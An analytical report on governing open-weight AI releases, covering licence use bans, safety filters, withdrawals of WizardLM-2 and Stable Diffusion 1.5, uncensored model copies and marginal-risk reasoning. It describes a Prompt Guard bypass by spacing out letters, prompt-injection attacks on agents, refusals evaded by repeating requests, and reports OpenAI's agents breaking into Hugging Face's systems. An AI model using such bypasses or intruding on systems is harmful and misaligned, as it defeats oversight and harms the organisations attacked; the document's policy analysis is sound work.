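Some bans are precise enough to change a deployer's plans. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity supplier that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid. Meta's policy forbids this, even if the supplier holds a government certificate for running critical infrastructure. The supplier may still use Llama for work unrelated to operating the grid.

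Other restrictions in the use policy have little to do with safety. Meta does not grant companies and individuals based in the European Union the right to use some Llama models that interpret images. But Meta says a company based elsewhere may build a product on these models, even using staff in its European office, and sell it to European customers. The restriction depends on where the licensee is based, so it does little to protect Europeans from harm the models might cause.

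Meta gave up most of its legal control over how Glimmer is used. Its model card mentions a usage policy and describes illegal uses as out of scope, but the Apache licence has no list of banned uses. Someone who ignored Meta's advice about guardrails would still have a valid licence. The licence makes users responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate, but this mainly protects Meta from blame, because it doesn't require them to take any particular precaution.

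Developers can't easily ban particular uses of a model and still release it under a true open-source licence. *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It* (Jasser, 2026) explains that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, requires that anyone be free to use the software for any purpose. A licence that bans helping terrorists therefore doesn't meet the definition, and neither does one that bans use by competitors.

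### The $20 million clause

Meta says the licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The main limit, according to Financial Express, applies to businesses that took in more than $20 million over the previous 12 months, counting their affiliates. They must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before they sell access to the model through an API or a similar service. Developers may still use the model to train smaller ones.

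Moonshot AI had introduced a similar clause for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that the clause covers businesses that let customers run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. It does not cover products in which the model only powers specific features, or services that only pass requests to another host. DeepSeek's permissive licences, by contrast, let hosts sell access without any revenue limit.

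These are commercial terms. Whether a host must sign depends on its revenue, not on how dangerous the model is or how well the host monitors its customers. A host with $15 million in revenue and no misuse monitoring doesn't need the agreement, while a host with $25 million and careful monitoring does.

The clause could still help safety because it gives the developer a list of hosts and a contract with each. Xu and Graham, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call Moonshot's threshold "comically low" and say that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. They see a political risk for Moonshot because the US government could regulate its commercial ties with hosts. A developer could use the same ties to require hosts to use filters, monitor for misuse and report serious incidents. Neither Meta, in its launch post, nor Financial Express says that the agreements for Muse Spark Open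 contain such requirements.

### Can a developer enforce a use restriction?

To enforce a ban, a developer has to discover the misuse, identify who is responsible and have some way to stop them. Discovering the misuse is already difficult. Meta says it can't see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model answers, unless they share it. It also can't see these exchanges in other companies' Llama products.

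On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the Chinese military's leading research academy, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use. They had described the adapted model, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. Meta's policy banned military uses, and the company replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

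The researchers had revealed the work themselves, months before Meta responded publicly. Meta could say they had no right to use the model, but it couldn't switch off their copy or check whether they had deleted it. An American company would also have little chance of enforcing a licence against a Chinese military institute in court. None of this shows that Llama gave the military an important capability, since the model was old by then and the Reuters report didn't establish that anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

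Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. This didn't contradict its response to the Chinese project, because a licensor can permit one user and refuse another. Meta still invites government agencies and others to request permission for uses its terms prohibit, and decides case by case. But the military ban was therefore partly a way for Meta to choose its users, so deployers can't infer from it that Meta found the model unsafe for military work.

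In March 2023, Meta used a copyright notice to have GitHub, a site for sharing code, remove a tool for downloading the leaked first LLaMA model. The dispute concerned access to the weights rather than how people used them.

Copyright may also be a weak basis for enforcing a licence. Lawyers disagree about whether it protects model weights, because an automated training process sets the values. If copyright doesn't apply, a developer has to rely on contract law, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to a contract.

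Use restrictions therefore work best on identifiable businesses with assets and a reputation. An electricity supplier's lawyers, for example, will probably read the critical infrastructure clause and tell the company to use another model, even if Meta never sues anyone.

### How an add-on filter works

Unlike licences, add-on filters don't depend on a court to enforce them. Most are classifiers, models that sort text into categories. A classifier reads each request before the main model does and blocks those that appear to break the rules. It can also check the main model's answer before the user sees it, which catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Because the classifier is separate, a deployer can replace it without retraining the main model.

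Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, sorts prompts and answers into categories such as violent crime, child exploitation and weapons capable of mass casualties. Prompt Guard, released in July 2024, is a much smaller model that screens prompts for attempts to manipulate the main model. Soon after its release, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence found that people could get past it by removing punctuation and putting spaces between the letters of a malicious prompt. Meta has since released a second version of Prompt Guard.

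OpenAI took a different approach in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that applies a policy written by the deployer. A gaming forum could ban discussion of cheating, for example, and change the rule the next day without training a new classifier. The model gives reasons for its decisions, which helps the deployer find mistakes. But it needs more time and computing power than a small classifier, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may perform better.

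All these filters miss some harmful text and block some harmless text. In Meta's 2024 tests, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless answers in English. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and flags 4% of the rest would block 950 harmful exchanges and about 40,000 harmless ones, or about 42 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. Everyday conversations are probably easier to classify than Meta's test examples, so the true ratio may be much better. Still, a deployer that loses customers over wrongly blocked answers has a reason to loosen or remove the filter.

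### Protecting the deployer or protecting everyone else

Deployers have a stronger motive to use filters when they would be the victims themselves. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The agent might then send the deployer's private files to the attacker.

Glimmer is fairly vulnerable to this. Meta reports that attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time on the Siren AgentDojo test. The rate was 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6. A company that connected any of these models to its email without further protection would be taking a considerable risk.

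Meta released LlamaFirewall in 2025 partly to address this problem. It combines the newer Prompt Guard with a second model that checks an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has diverted it from its task, and a scanner for insecure code. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta tested the first two parts in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with hidden attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17.6% to 1.75%, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. Many businesses would accept that loss, but these were Meta's own results, and attackers will adapt to a published defence.

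Deployers have a much weaker incentive to filter requests about biological weapons. The deployer pays for the filter and loses some legitimate customers, while almost all the benefit goes to people outside the company. A licence could correct this by requiring the filter. Meta recommends guardrails for Glimmer but chose a licence that can't require them.

A developer also can't count the deployers that follow its advice, and download numbers don't help much. People downloaded the compressed versions of Glimmer about 137,000 times in one month, according to its Hugging Face page, but that number includes hobbyists who tried the model once and may include companies that serve thousands of customers.

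Anyone who wants to misuse a model can leave out the filter. Semafor's *View*, an opinion piece about Kimi K3, concludes that society should prepare for powerful models without guardrails.

### How much can hosts do?

The best argument for relying on deployers is that most people won't run a large model themselves. Muse Spark Open is so large that most customers will find it easier to pay a hosting company. At launch, Meta named seven platforms that offered the model through an API, including Groq, Together AI and Nebius. A host can see requests, run filters and close accounts. TechCentral.ie reports that Nebius also receives substantial investment from Meta, which may give Meta influence over Nebius beyond the licence.

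Hosts can add restrictions even when the developer has imposed none. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, but NVIDIA offers a trial service running the model under its own service terms and model agreement, according to the service's page, *Muse Glimmer*. A customer who breaks those terms can lose access to the service, whatever rights the original licence gives them.

This makes hosts a reasonable place to control common harms such as scams and harassment. Large hosts have staff to handle complaints and a reputation to protect. A developer that signs agreements with them could set the same minimum standard for all of them. Customers may then move to a less strict host, so the standard would have to cover small hosts as well as those above a revenue threshold.

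The reply is weaker for small models. Meta promotes Glimmer for use without cloud services or even a network connection, so there may be no host to intervene. A well-funded group can run a large model by renting servers and loading the weights itself. The server company knows who is paying, but it doesn't normally monitor what a customer's private software is doing.

Hosts could therefore supervise most of a large model's users and still miss the few most likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can reasonably count on hosts' filters when estimating how many ordinary customers will write scams. But when assessing whether the weights could help a determined group build a biological weapon, it should assume that the group will run its own copy without a filter.

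## What can a developer still do after the weights are out?

A developer cannot control downloaded copies, but it can still influence new downloads, the companies that host the model and the people who might be harmed by it.

| Action | What it can achieve | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports of misuse | Shows the developer some of what people do with the model | None |
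| Test modified versions that others have published | Can reveal abilities the original tests missed | None |
| Publish a warning | Tells deployers what to fix or avoid | Depends on whether their owners read it and act |
| Publish an improved version | Offers a safer replacement | Helps only users who switch |
| Stop offering the download | Slows the spread | None |
| Ask platforms to remove other people's copies | Makes the model harder to find | None on private copies |
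| Ask companies that run the model to restrict it | Limits what their customers can do | None on private copies |
| Help defenders prepare | Makes attacks less likely to succeed | Reduces the harm that any copy can do |

Warnings and improved versions work better against accidents than against misuse. If a model often writes insecure code, companies that build on it have good reason to install a corrected version, although the developer can't make them. Tse and colleagues warn that many applications can depend on a few open models, so one uncorrected flaw can cause many related failures. But someone misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a less useful one.

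Helping defenders is the only action that works against someone misusing a private copy of the weights. But it can be slow, and the developer usually depends on other people for much of the work.

### What Meta promises to do after a release

In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises to update a model's preparedness report "promptly" if a change in circumstances, such as a major incident or a move from closed to open release, materially alters its earlier risk assessment. Meta also has an incident response programme, which identifies incidents from internal and external sources and reports critical ones "as appropriate".

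Both promises can cover downloaded copies because neither depends on who runs the model. If investigators traced a serious attack to a private copy of Muse Spark Open, Meta might have to revise its report. The revision would warn other people but wouldn't affect the attacker's copy.

Meta promises to monitor for malicious cyber use only "across our products". For chemical and biological risks, it says more generally that it will keep monitoring how well its safeguards work after deployment. With an open-weight model, Meta could do this by testing the published version against new attacks, but it could not watch private copies.

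Under Meta's framework, safeguards "would be required throughout the model lifecycle" if a model reaches an operational threshold, but Meta can't fully deliver this for open weights. Minor modifications also inherit the original model's risk threshold and need at least equivalent safeguards. This rule doesn't bind other people who modify Meta's models, because Meta defines frontier AI as models that it is developing itself.

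Meta's plans to help defenders may do more to address the risk from downloaded copies. When a model reaches the cyber threshold, Meta will study how much it helps attackers and defenders, and consider giving special access to groups such as large software providers and widely used open-source projects. Special access is most useful before an open release, because afterwards attackers have the model too. Meta also promises to keep creating tools that help organisations improve their security, and it could continue this work after the release.

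Meta's framework has no procedure for withdrawing released weights or asking others to delete them. The company lists better monitoring of deployed models as a subject for research.

Google can't monitor private copies of Gemma 4 either. Tse and colleagues address the problem more directly. They identify which standard safety procedures rely on the developer's control of the model and adapt them for open weights. But if a released model proves too dangerous, the adapted procedures still depend on other people to respond.

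### WizardLM-2: withdrawn within hours

On 15 April 2024, WizardLM, a Microsoft AI team, released two versions of its WizardLM-2 language model. The larger had 141 billion parameters, and the team called it the best open model in its own tests of complex tasks. Microsoft took both versions down a few hours later. WizardLM explained that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which was required for new models, and promised to run the test and re-release the models as soon as possible. About ten months later, the team's Hugging Face feed still showed no re-release.

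Several people had downloaded the model before Microsoft removed it, and they posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The model's Apache 2.0 licence allowed them to share it. One copy, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still available in July 2026 and had 9,808 downloads in the previous month. People could also use the model through commercial hosts, without downloading it, for more than two and a half years after Microsoft withdrew it. No provider has served the model since 18 November 2026, according to *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a page on OpenRouter, which connects customers to hosts.

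OctoAI, a hosting company, had put the model online just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept it available and worked with a testing company, Vijil, to check it for toxicity. In OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the model passed 98.33% of the tests on average, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model it was based on. OctoAI gives a total of 92.93% for another Mixtral model, but that model's category scores in the same table average about 98.5%. WizardLM-2 therefore did about as well as that model, which was already in wide use.

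OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result. The tests covered content such as insults, threats and profanity, so they don't show whether the model was dangerous in other ways. But Microsoft withdrew the model over a missed procedure and reported no particular danger. Hosts and volunteers might have been less willing to keep sharing it after a warning about a specific danger.

The withdrawal may also have made the model more popular. OctoAI describes a surge of interest from people who assumed the model was toxic. The only version Microsoft could still fully control was a third one, with 70 billion parameters, which the team had announced but not yet released.

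### Stable Diffusion 1.5: withdrawn after two years

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had been public for much longer when Runway, the company that offered it on Hugging Face, removed it in late August 2024. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to sexually explicit images of children. It also said that an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion was the most popular model for generating explicit images.

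Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models and code that it hadn't actively maintained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had contacted Runway days earlier to ask why the model was still available. The timing suggests outside pressure played a part but doesn't prove Runway's explanation was false.

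A community group had put a replacement on Hugging Face by 7 September, little more than a week after the removal. The *SD v1.5* listing there showed a count of 3.77 million in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. The figure is unlabelled, but the site normally shows downloads over the past month. The number of users was probably much smaller, because automated systems can download the same file repeatedly.

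Individuals also posted copies. ZXC172 describes one as an "archival re-upload" (*Stable Diffusion v1.5*), and flishh calls another a mirror of Runway's deleted page (*Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*). People could still find the model on the same platform under almost the same name.

Neither ABC News nor 404 Media mentions Runway or Microsoft asking platforms to remove these copies. The two cases show what happens when a company deletes its own page. A sustained effort to remove copies might achieve more, though platforms may hesitate. In an earlier dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's page. Hugging Face flagged the page while it waited for a formal legal request and asked both companies to explain their positions, according to *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on its site. That dispute concerned intellectual property, and a platform might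 act faster on evidence of a serious danger.

When one platform removes models, users can move them to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had banned models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, and that some shared software for transferring models in batches.

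### Tracking modified models

Developers can see some of the changes people make to their models by looking at the versions those people publish. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose publishers had deliberately stopped them from refusing requests. It found 3,471 of these models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 per model.

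Removing a modified model does not remove the copies that other people have made from it. Other people made about 1,800 copies from one publisher's 192 modified models. A platform could do more by acting against the accounts that repackage models, because three of them produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three published 936 copies, and its account has since disappeared from Hugging Face. But other accounts can post replacements, and other sites also host copies.

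10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to such models, and classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. Growth in new applications tracked the availability of easy-to-install copies more closely than it tracked the number of modified models. This suggests that removing easy-to-install copies could reduce casual misuse, even if determined users can manage without them.

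The problem is also growing quickly. Producers published about 89 original modified models per month until late 2025, when a new tool automated much of the work, and about 338 per month afterwards. Meta's Llama family accounted for 52% of the entries based on identifiable Western models, so Meta could learn a lot by studying them.

This kind of search finds only what people publish, and someone preparing an attack has little reason to post their modified model or label it clearly. 10a Labs also relied heavily on keywords and used a language model to classify the results, so it will have missed some models and misclassified others. Casper and colleagues point out that it is difficult to track how models spread, what people use them for and what effects they have, and that this makes it harder to study the risks and find good places to intervene.

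A developer could also regularly test the most popular modified versions of its model for dangerous abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that a safety result for the original doesn't carry over to versions that other people create, and that the gap grows as they modify those versions again. Meta's framework doesn't promise such tests, although it allows Meta to re-evaluate models when it revises the framework.

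### Tracing an output to a model

A report of misuse is much more useful to a developer if someone can tell which model was involved. An investigator may find the model on a suspect's computer, but often has only the text or images it produced.

A developer can try to watermark a model's output with a hidden pattern that software can detect. A company that hosts a model can add the watermark to everything the model produces, but people who run open weights themselves can skip that step. The developer can instead build the watermark into the weights, though Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove it by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it generates answers. A watermark may still help trace careless users, but its absence doesn't show that an output came from a different model or from a person.

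Exact copies of the weights are easier to identify. A platform can calculate a hash, a short code based on a file's contents, and block uploads with the same hash. But compression changes the file and its hash, so the platform would need to check the thousands of compressed copies in other ways, such as reading their descriptions or comparing how the models behave.

### When a released model proves more dangerous than expected

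Suppose Meta learns six months after a release that people can retrain the model to give novices serious help with a biological weapon. It could take these steps:

1. Stop offering the model and pause related open releases while testers check the finding.
2. Alert relevant authorities and defenders privately, including what they need to prepare.
3. Ask platforms to remove the original, its compressed copies and popular modified versions, and ask hosts to restrict access.
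4. Tell deployers which uses to stop and offer a safer replacement, without publishing instructions that would help an attacker.
5. Correct the tests that missed the danger and recheck other models that passed them.

Taking down a download page before the finding is certain could cause a false alarm, but Meta can restore the page later, whereas it can't recover copies that people download while it investigates. Public warnings are a harder choice because they help honest users protect themselves but also tell misusers which model to look for. A sudden withdrawal attracts attention even without a detailed warning, as happened with WizardLM-2.

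Meta's framework covers only part of this problem. Meta would have to update the preparedness report promptly if the finding materially changed its risk assessment, and its incident response programme could help it alert others. But the risk thresholds set conditions for developing and deploying a model, with no rule for a model whose risk rises from moderate to high after its weights are public. Meta also sets no deadline for contacting hosts and doesn't say what evidence would make it stop offering a model, so its executives would have to make those decisions while people continued to download the weights.

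## Does one developer's restraint matter if rivals release similar weights?

A developer that keeps its weights private avoids the problem of recalling them. But if a rival releases a similar model a few months later, people who want to misuse such a model will still get one, so the developer's restraint delays their access. The length of the delay depends on how far ahead the developer is and what its rivals would have done if it had released its weights.

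### What marginal risk means

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out how to study the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do. Most of the group were academics, but it included researchers at Meta and Hugging Face, which both had an interest in open releases. They proposed six steps for any given type of misuse:

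1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could improve the defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. The incomplete studies could still be right, but they didn't show that open models had increased the risk. In their own preliminary analysis, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They rated the added risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable, because people were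 already fine-tuning open models to depict particular individuals.

The low rating for software flaws may no longer hold. *Open-weight models*, an index of work by the research institute Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3. For six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, the model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Kapoor and colleagues had acknowledged that their rating assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attack and defence.

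NTIA, the US agency that reviewed open weights in 2024, used a narrower definition. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater than each of these:

- the risk from similar models with closed weights
- the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models
- the risk from weights that were already public

Under the last condition, a rival's release can reduce a model's marginal risk to almost nothing without making the model any safer. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It was considering whether the government should treat open weights more strictly than other technology, not whether a company should publish a particular model. Kapoor and colleagues also said their method couldn't settle release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover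 dangers that nobody has thought of.

NTIA also pointed out that most research is on models that are already public, so evidence about a new model's marginal risk may become available only after its release.

### How frameworks take account of rivals

Meta supported this kind of comparison in its 2024 comments to NTIA, and its 2025 framework included a version of it, the "net new" condition. Since April 2026, however, an outcome can count as new even if a rival's model already makes it possible.

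Rivals' models still affect Meta's assessments. Under its April 2026 framework, Meta tests a reference class of similar models and publishes the results in its preparedness reports. It also considers reported incidents involving other relevant models when it judges residual risk. Evidence from rivals' models could make Meta more cautious as well as less. If criminals began using Kimi K3 in attacks, for example, that would be evidence of what they might do with a similar model from Meta.

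OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

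That last condition is reasonable for a closed model, because OpenAI can run a better filter than its rival does. It is much harder to meet with open weights. If a rival has published a dangerous model whose refusals people can remove, OpenAI could claim better protection for an equally dangerous open model only if the new model's safeguards survived retraining.

Tse and colleagues base the amount of checking a release needs on how the open model compares with the best closed ones. They recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for a model that surpasses them, standard tests for one that matches them, and lighter checks for one well below. This concentrates effort on the most capable models, but a model well below the best closed ones could still be the most dangerous model that anyone can download.

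### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI measured general ability using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
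|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't clearly better. Its test was lenient, counting an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of estimates made by resampling the data. The gap was four months by this test, and six when Epoch AI required a higher score outright. Epoch AI hadn't published a newer estimate of general ability by late November.

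The true gap is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers optimise more heavily for public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks indicate. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may lower their scores and make the gap look longer than it is.

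AISI found that the gap varied by task. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI cautioned that its results didn't show whether open models would match them. Epoch AI's October figure might mean that open models have fallen back a little, though the two organisations used different tests.

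Findings from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are broadly consistent with this. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release. It also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Meta's position in April and in October

When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, people could already download better models. Lambert ranks it above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The Indian Express reports that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 score higher than it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents. In September, Xiaomi had claimed that its own open model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, was slightly ahead of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, which would put MiMo-V2.6-Pro ahead of Muse Spark Open.

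Meta's restraint could make more of a difference in April, when it kept the original Muse Spark closed. That model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, an open model released 12 days later, scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but publishing Muse Spark would probably have given people a more capable model than any they could download at the time. By October, Meta could publish a later version and add much less to what was already available.

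So the wait probably reduced the marginal risk, whatever Meta's reasons for it. But general rankings are not enough to establish this for biological weapons, because a model can trail others overall and still be the most capable in one dangerous area.

### What a four-month head start is worth

Suppose a dangerous open-weight model would be useful to misusers for 24 months and cause harm at a steady rate throughout. If a rival will release an equally capable model 4 months later regardless, misusers will have the same ability from then on. The first release therefore adds 4 months of harm rather than 24.

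This result depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time and gives the added harm in months at the original rate.

| Assumption | Calculation | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| The rival certainly releases an equal model in 4 months | 4 | 4 months |
| There is a 25% chance that the rival never does | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 24 | 9 months |
| The rival can do it in 4 months only by copying the first model, and would otherwise need 12 | 12 | 12 months |
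| The rival's model alone would cause 60% as much harm, because fewer people would use it | 4 + 20 × 0.4 | 12 months |
| The release also helps the rival publish its next model, which is twice as harmful, 3 months sooner | 4 + 3 × 1 | 7 months |

Developers can't be sure what their rivals will do. In mid-October, Lambert remarked that the makers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had released no successors since July and August. A company that had counted on a new Chinese model every few months would have been wrong, at least for a while.

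Copying is also hard to rule out, because rivals can fine-tune published weights or train their own models on the outputs. Epoch AI and AISI measured the gap while companies were releasing models and learning from one another, so their estimates don't show how quickly a rival would catch up if the leading open developers stopped publishing.

The number of people who use a model could matter a lot for everyday harm. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out earlier. A Chinese model might therefore lead to fewer accidents and scams than a comparable American one. Popularity matters less for catastrophic risks, because a skilled group planning an attack would pick whichever model worked best.

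Even a four-month gap can be useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

### When every release adds only a little

Suppose four developers take turns releasing open models, one every three months. Each promises not to raise novices' success rate at a dangerous task by more than 3 percentage points above what the best existing open model allows. After two years, their eight releases could have raised the rate by 24 points without any of them breaking its promise. Tse and colleagues repeat the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s warning about this kind of build-up, and OpenAI's researchers raised the same concern about gpt-oss.

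Leaving recent AI models out of the baseline, as Meta began doing for new outcomes in 2026, largely prevents this. Each developer then has to count the whole 24 points. But a company may have to withhold a model whose release would make no difference, because rivals have already caused the harm.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release, but they don't say whether it should go up or down. A developer could lower its threshold because the total danger has grown, or raise it because its own model now matters less.

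Defences also improve between releases, which is why Kapoor and colleagues included them in their method. If software companies use each new model to fix the flaws it can find, eight small steps may do less harm than one large one. This argument holds only if defenders keep up. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 exploited the period between when a fix was published and when it reached users' computers.

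A company could also say that it isn't responsible for the total, since cancelling its own release would barely change it. In the example, cancelling one release leaves the total at 21 points if the other developers keep their promises. This small reduction lasts because later developers have to start from a lower baseline. If they are limited by their technology rather than their promises, they will soon make up the difference.

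These replies suggest that a fixed baseline is better for judging whether a model is dangerous, and marginal risk is better for estimating how much withholding it would help. The gpt-oss assessment combined the two measures in roughly this way.

### Zuckerberg's argument for wide distribution

Zuckerberg took the argument further in an essay on 10 August 2026, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. According to Mint, he described "a balance of power favouring people" as the foundation for addressing safety risks. He argued that a small number of companies or institutions shouldn't control superintelligence, and that open-source AI prevents this by giving more people access to advanced models. If he is right, each additional release makes power harder to concentrate, so a rival's release does more than give Meta an excuse to publish its own model.

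Some evidence suggests that open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has AI specialists on its staff, unlike most hospitals.

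The argument about power also has limits. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave, but don't expect open models to reduce concentration in the markets for computing and specialised hardware. A small organisation that downloads Muse Spark Open still needs expensive equipment or a hosting company to run it.

Developers can also distribute AI widely without publishing the most dangerous model available, because a somewhat older or weaker one still gives people an alternative to the big companies' products.

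### Should American open models replace Chinese ones?

Zuckerberg also argued for open releases on national grounds. Mint reports that he wanted the US government to reduce what he called friction, mainly restrictions on training data that foreign laboratories don't face, so that American open models could lead. He warned that falling behind could become a larger and longer-lasting security problem than individual risks from AI. An Indian Express editorial similarly describes a contest to supply the open model that developers everywhere will build on, in which the winner would also gain influence over technical standards.

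Meta has a reasonable chance of winning users. Lambert estimates that October's releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He thinks Muse Spark Open is good enough to benefit from the usual preference for Western models, although its restrictive licence may put some companies off.

Replacing Chinese models could also improve safety. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but AISI could usually get past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Lambert thinks the extra safety training in Muse Spark Open lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only about one point. If that training works well, companies that switch to Meta's model may have fewer accidents and less casual misuse.

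But a new American model doesn't remove the Chinese ones. Someone planning an attack can still download Kimi K3, or retrain Meta's model until it stops refusing. The safety benefit therefore depends on ordinary users switching to the American model, which does little to reduce the catastrophic risks that Meta's framework covers.

In his essay, Zuckerberg supports export controls on advanced chips to slow China's progress, but published weights give Chinese companies the results of training on American chips. He also defended distillation from stronger models, which helps followers catch up. He could plausibly reply that the controls still limit how many new models China can train, but they achieve less the more often American companies publish strong models.

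### Holding back alone or together

Papadatos argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". For the company in front, this advice makes sense even if nobody else follows it. Lambert places Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Publishing the weights of these two Meta models would almost close the gap between open and closed models immediately, and defenders would lose most of the preparation time that AISI describes. Meta couldn't justify the release by pointing to an equivalent open model, because none exists yet. Withholding the weights would be worthwhile even if a Chinese developer caught up in 2027.

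Developers can delay misuse for longer by holding back together, as long as enough of them take part. Suppose one company could release a dangerous model now, a second in 4 months and a third in 8. If only the first holds back, misusers wait 4 months. If the first two agree to hold back for a year, misusers wait 8 months, until the third company's release. They wait the full year only if all three join. The value of an agreement therefore depends on how far the best developer outside it lags behind those inside.

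Chinese developers would have to take part, and there are modest signs that some might. Z.AI, a leading publisher of open weights, helped write the recommendations by Tse and colleagues, who favour stricter thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. They also cite a United Nations scientific panel's call for shared, standardised thresholds. Z.AI has therefore accepted in principle that it should sometimes withhold weights. But these are only recommendations, and Z.AI's competitors haven't signed them.

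An agreement would also need a common way to measure the gap between closed and open models. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government track how long abilities take to spread from leading closed models to open ones, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Regular estimates would let companies see how long their restraint was delaying that spread.

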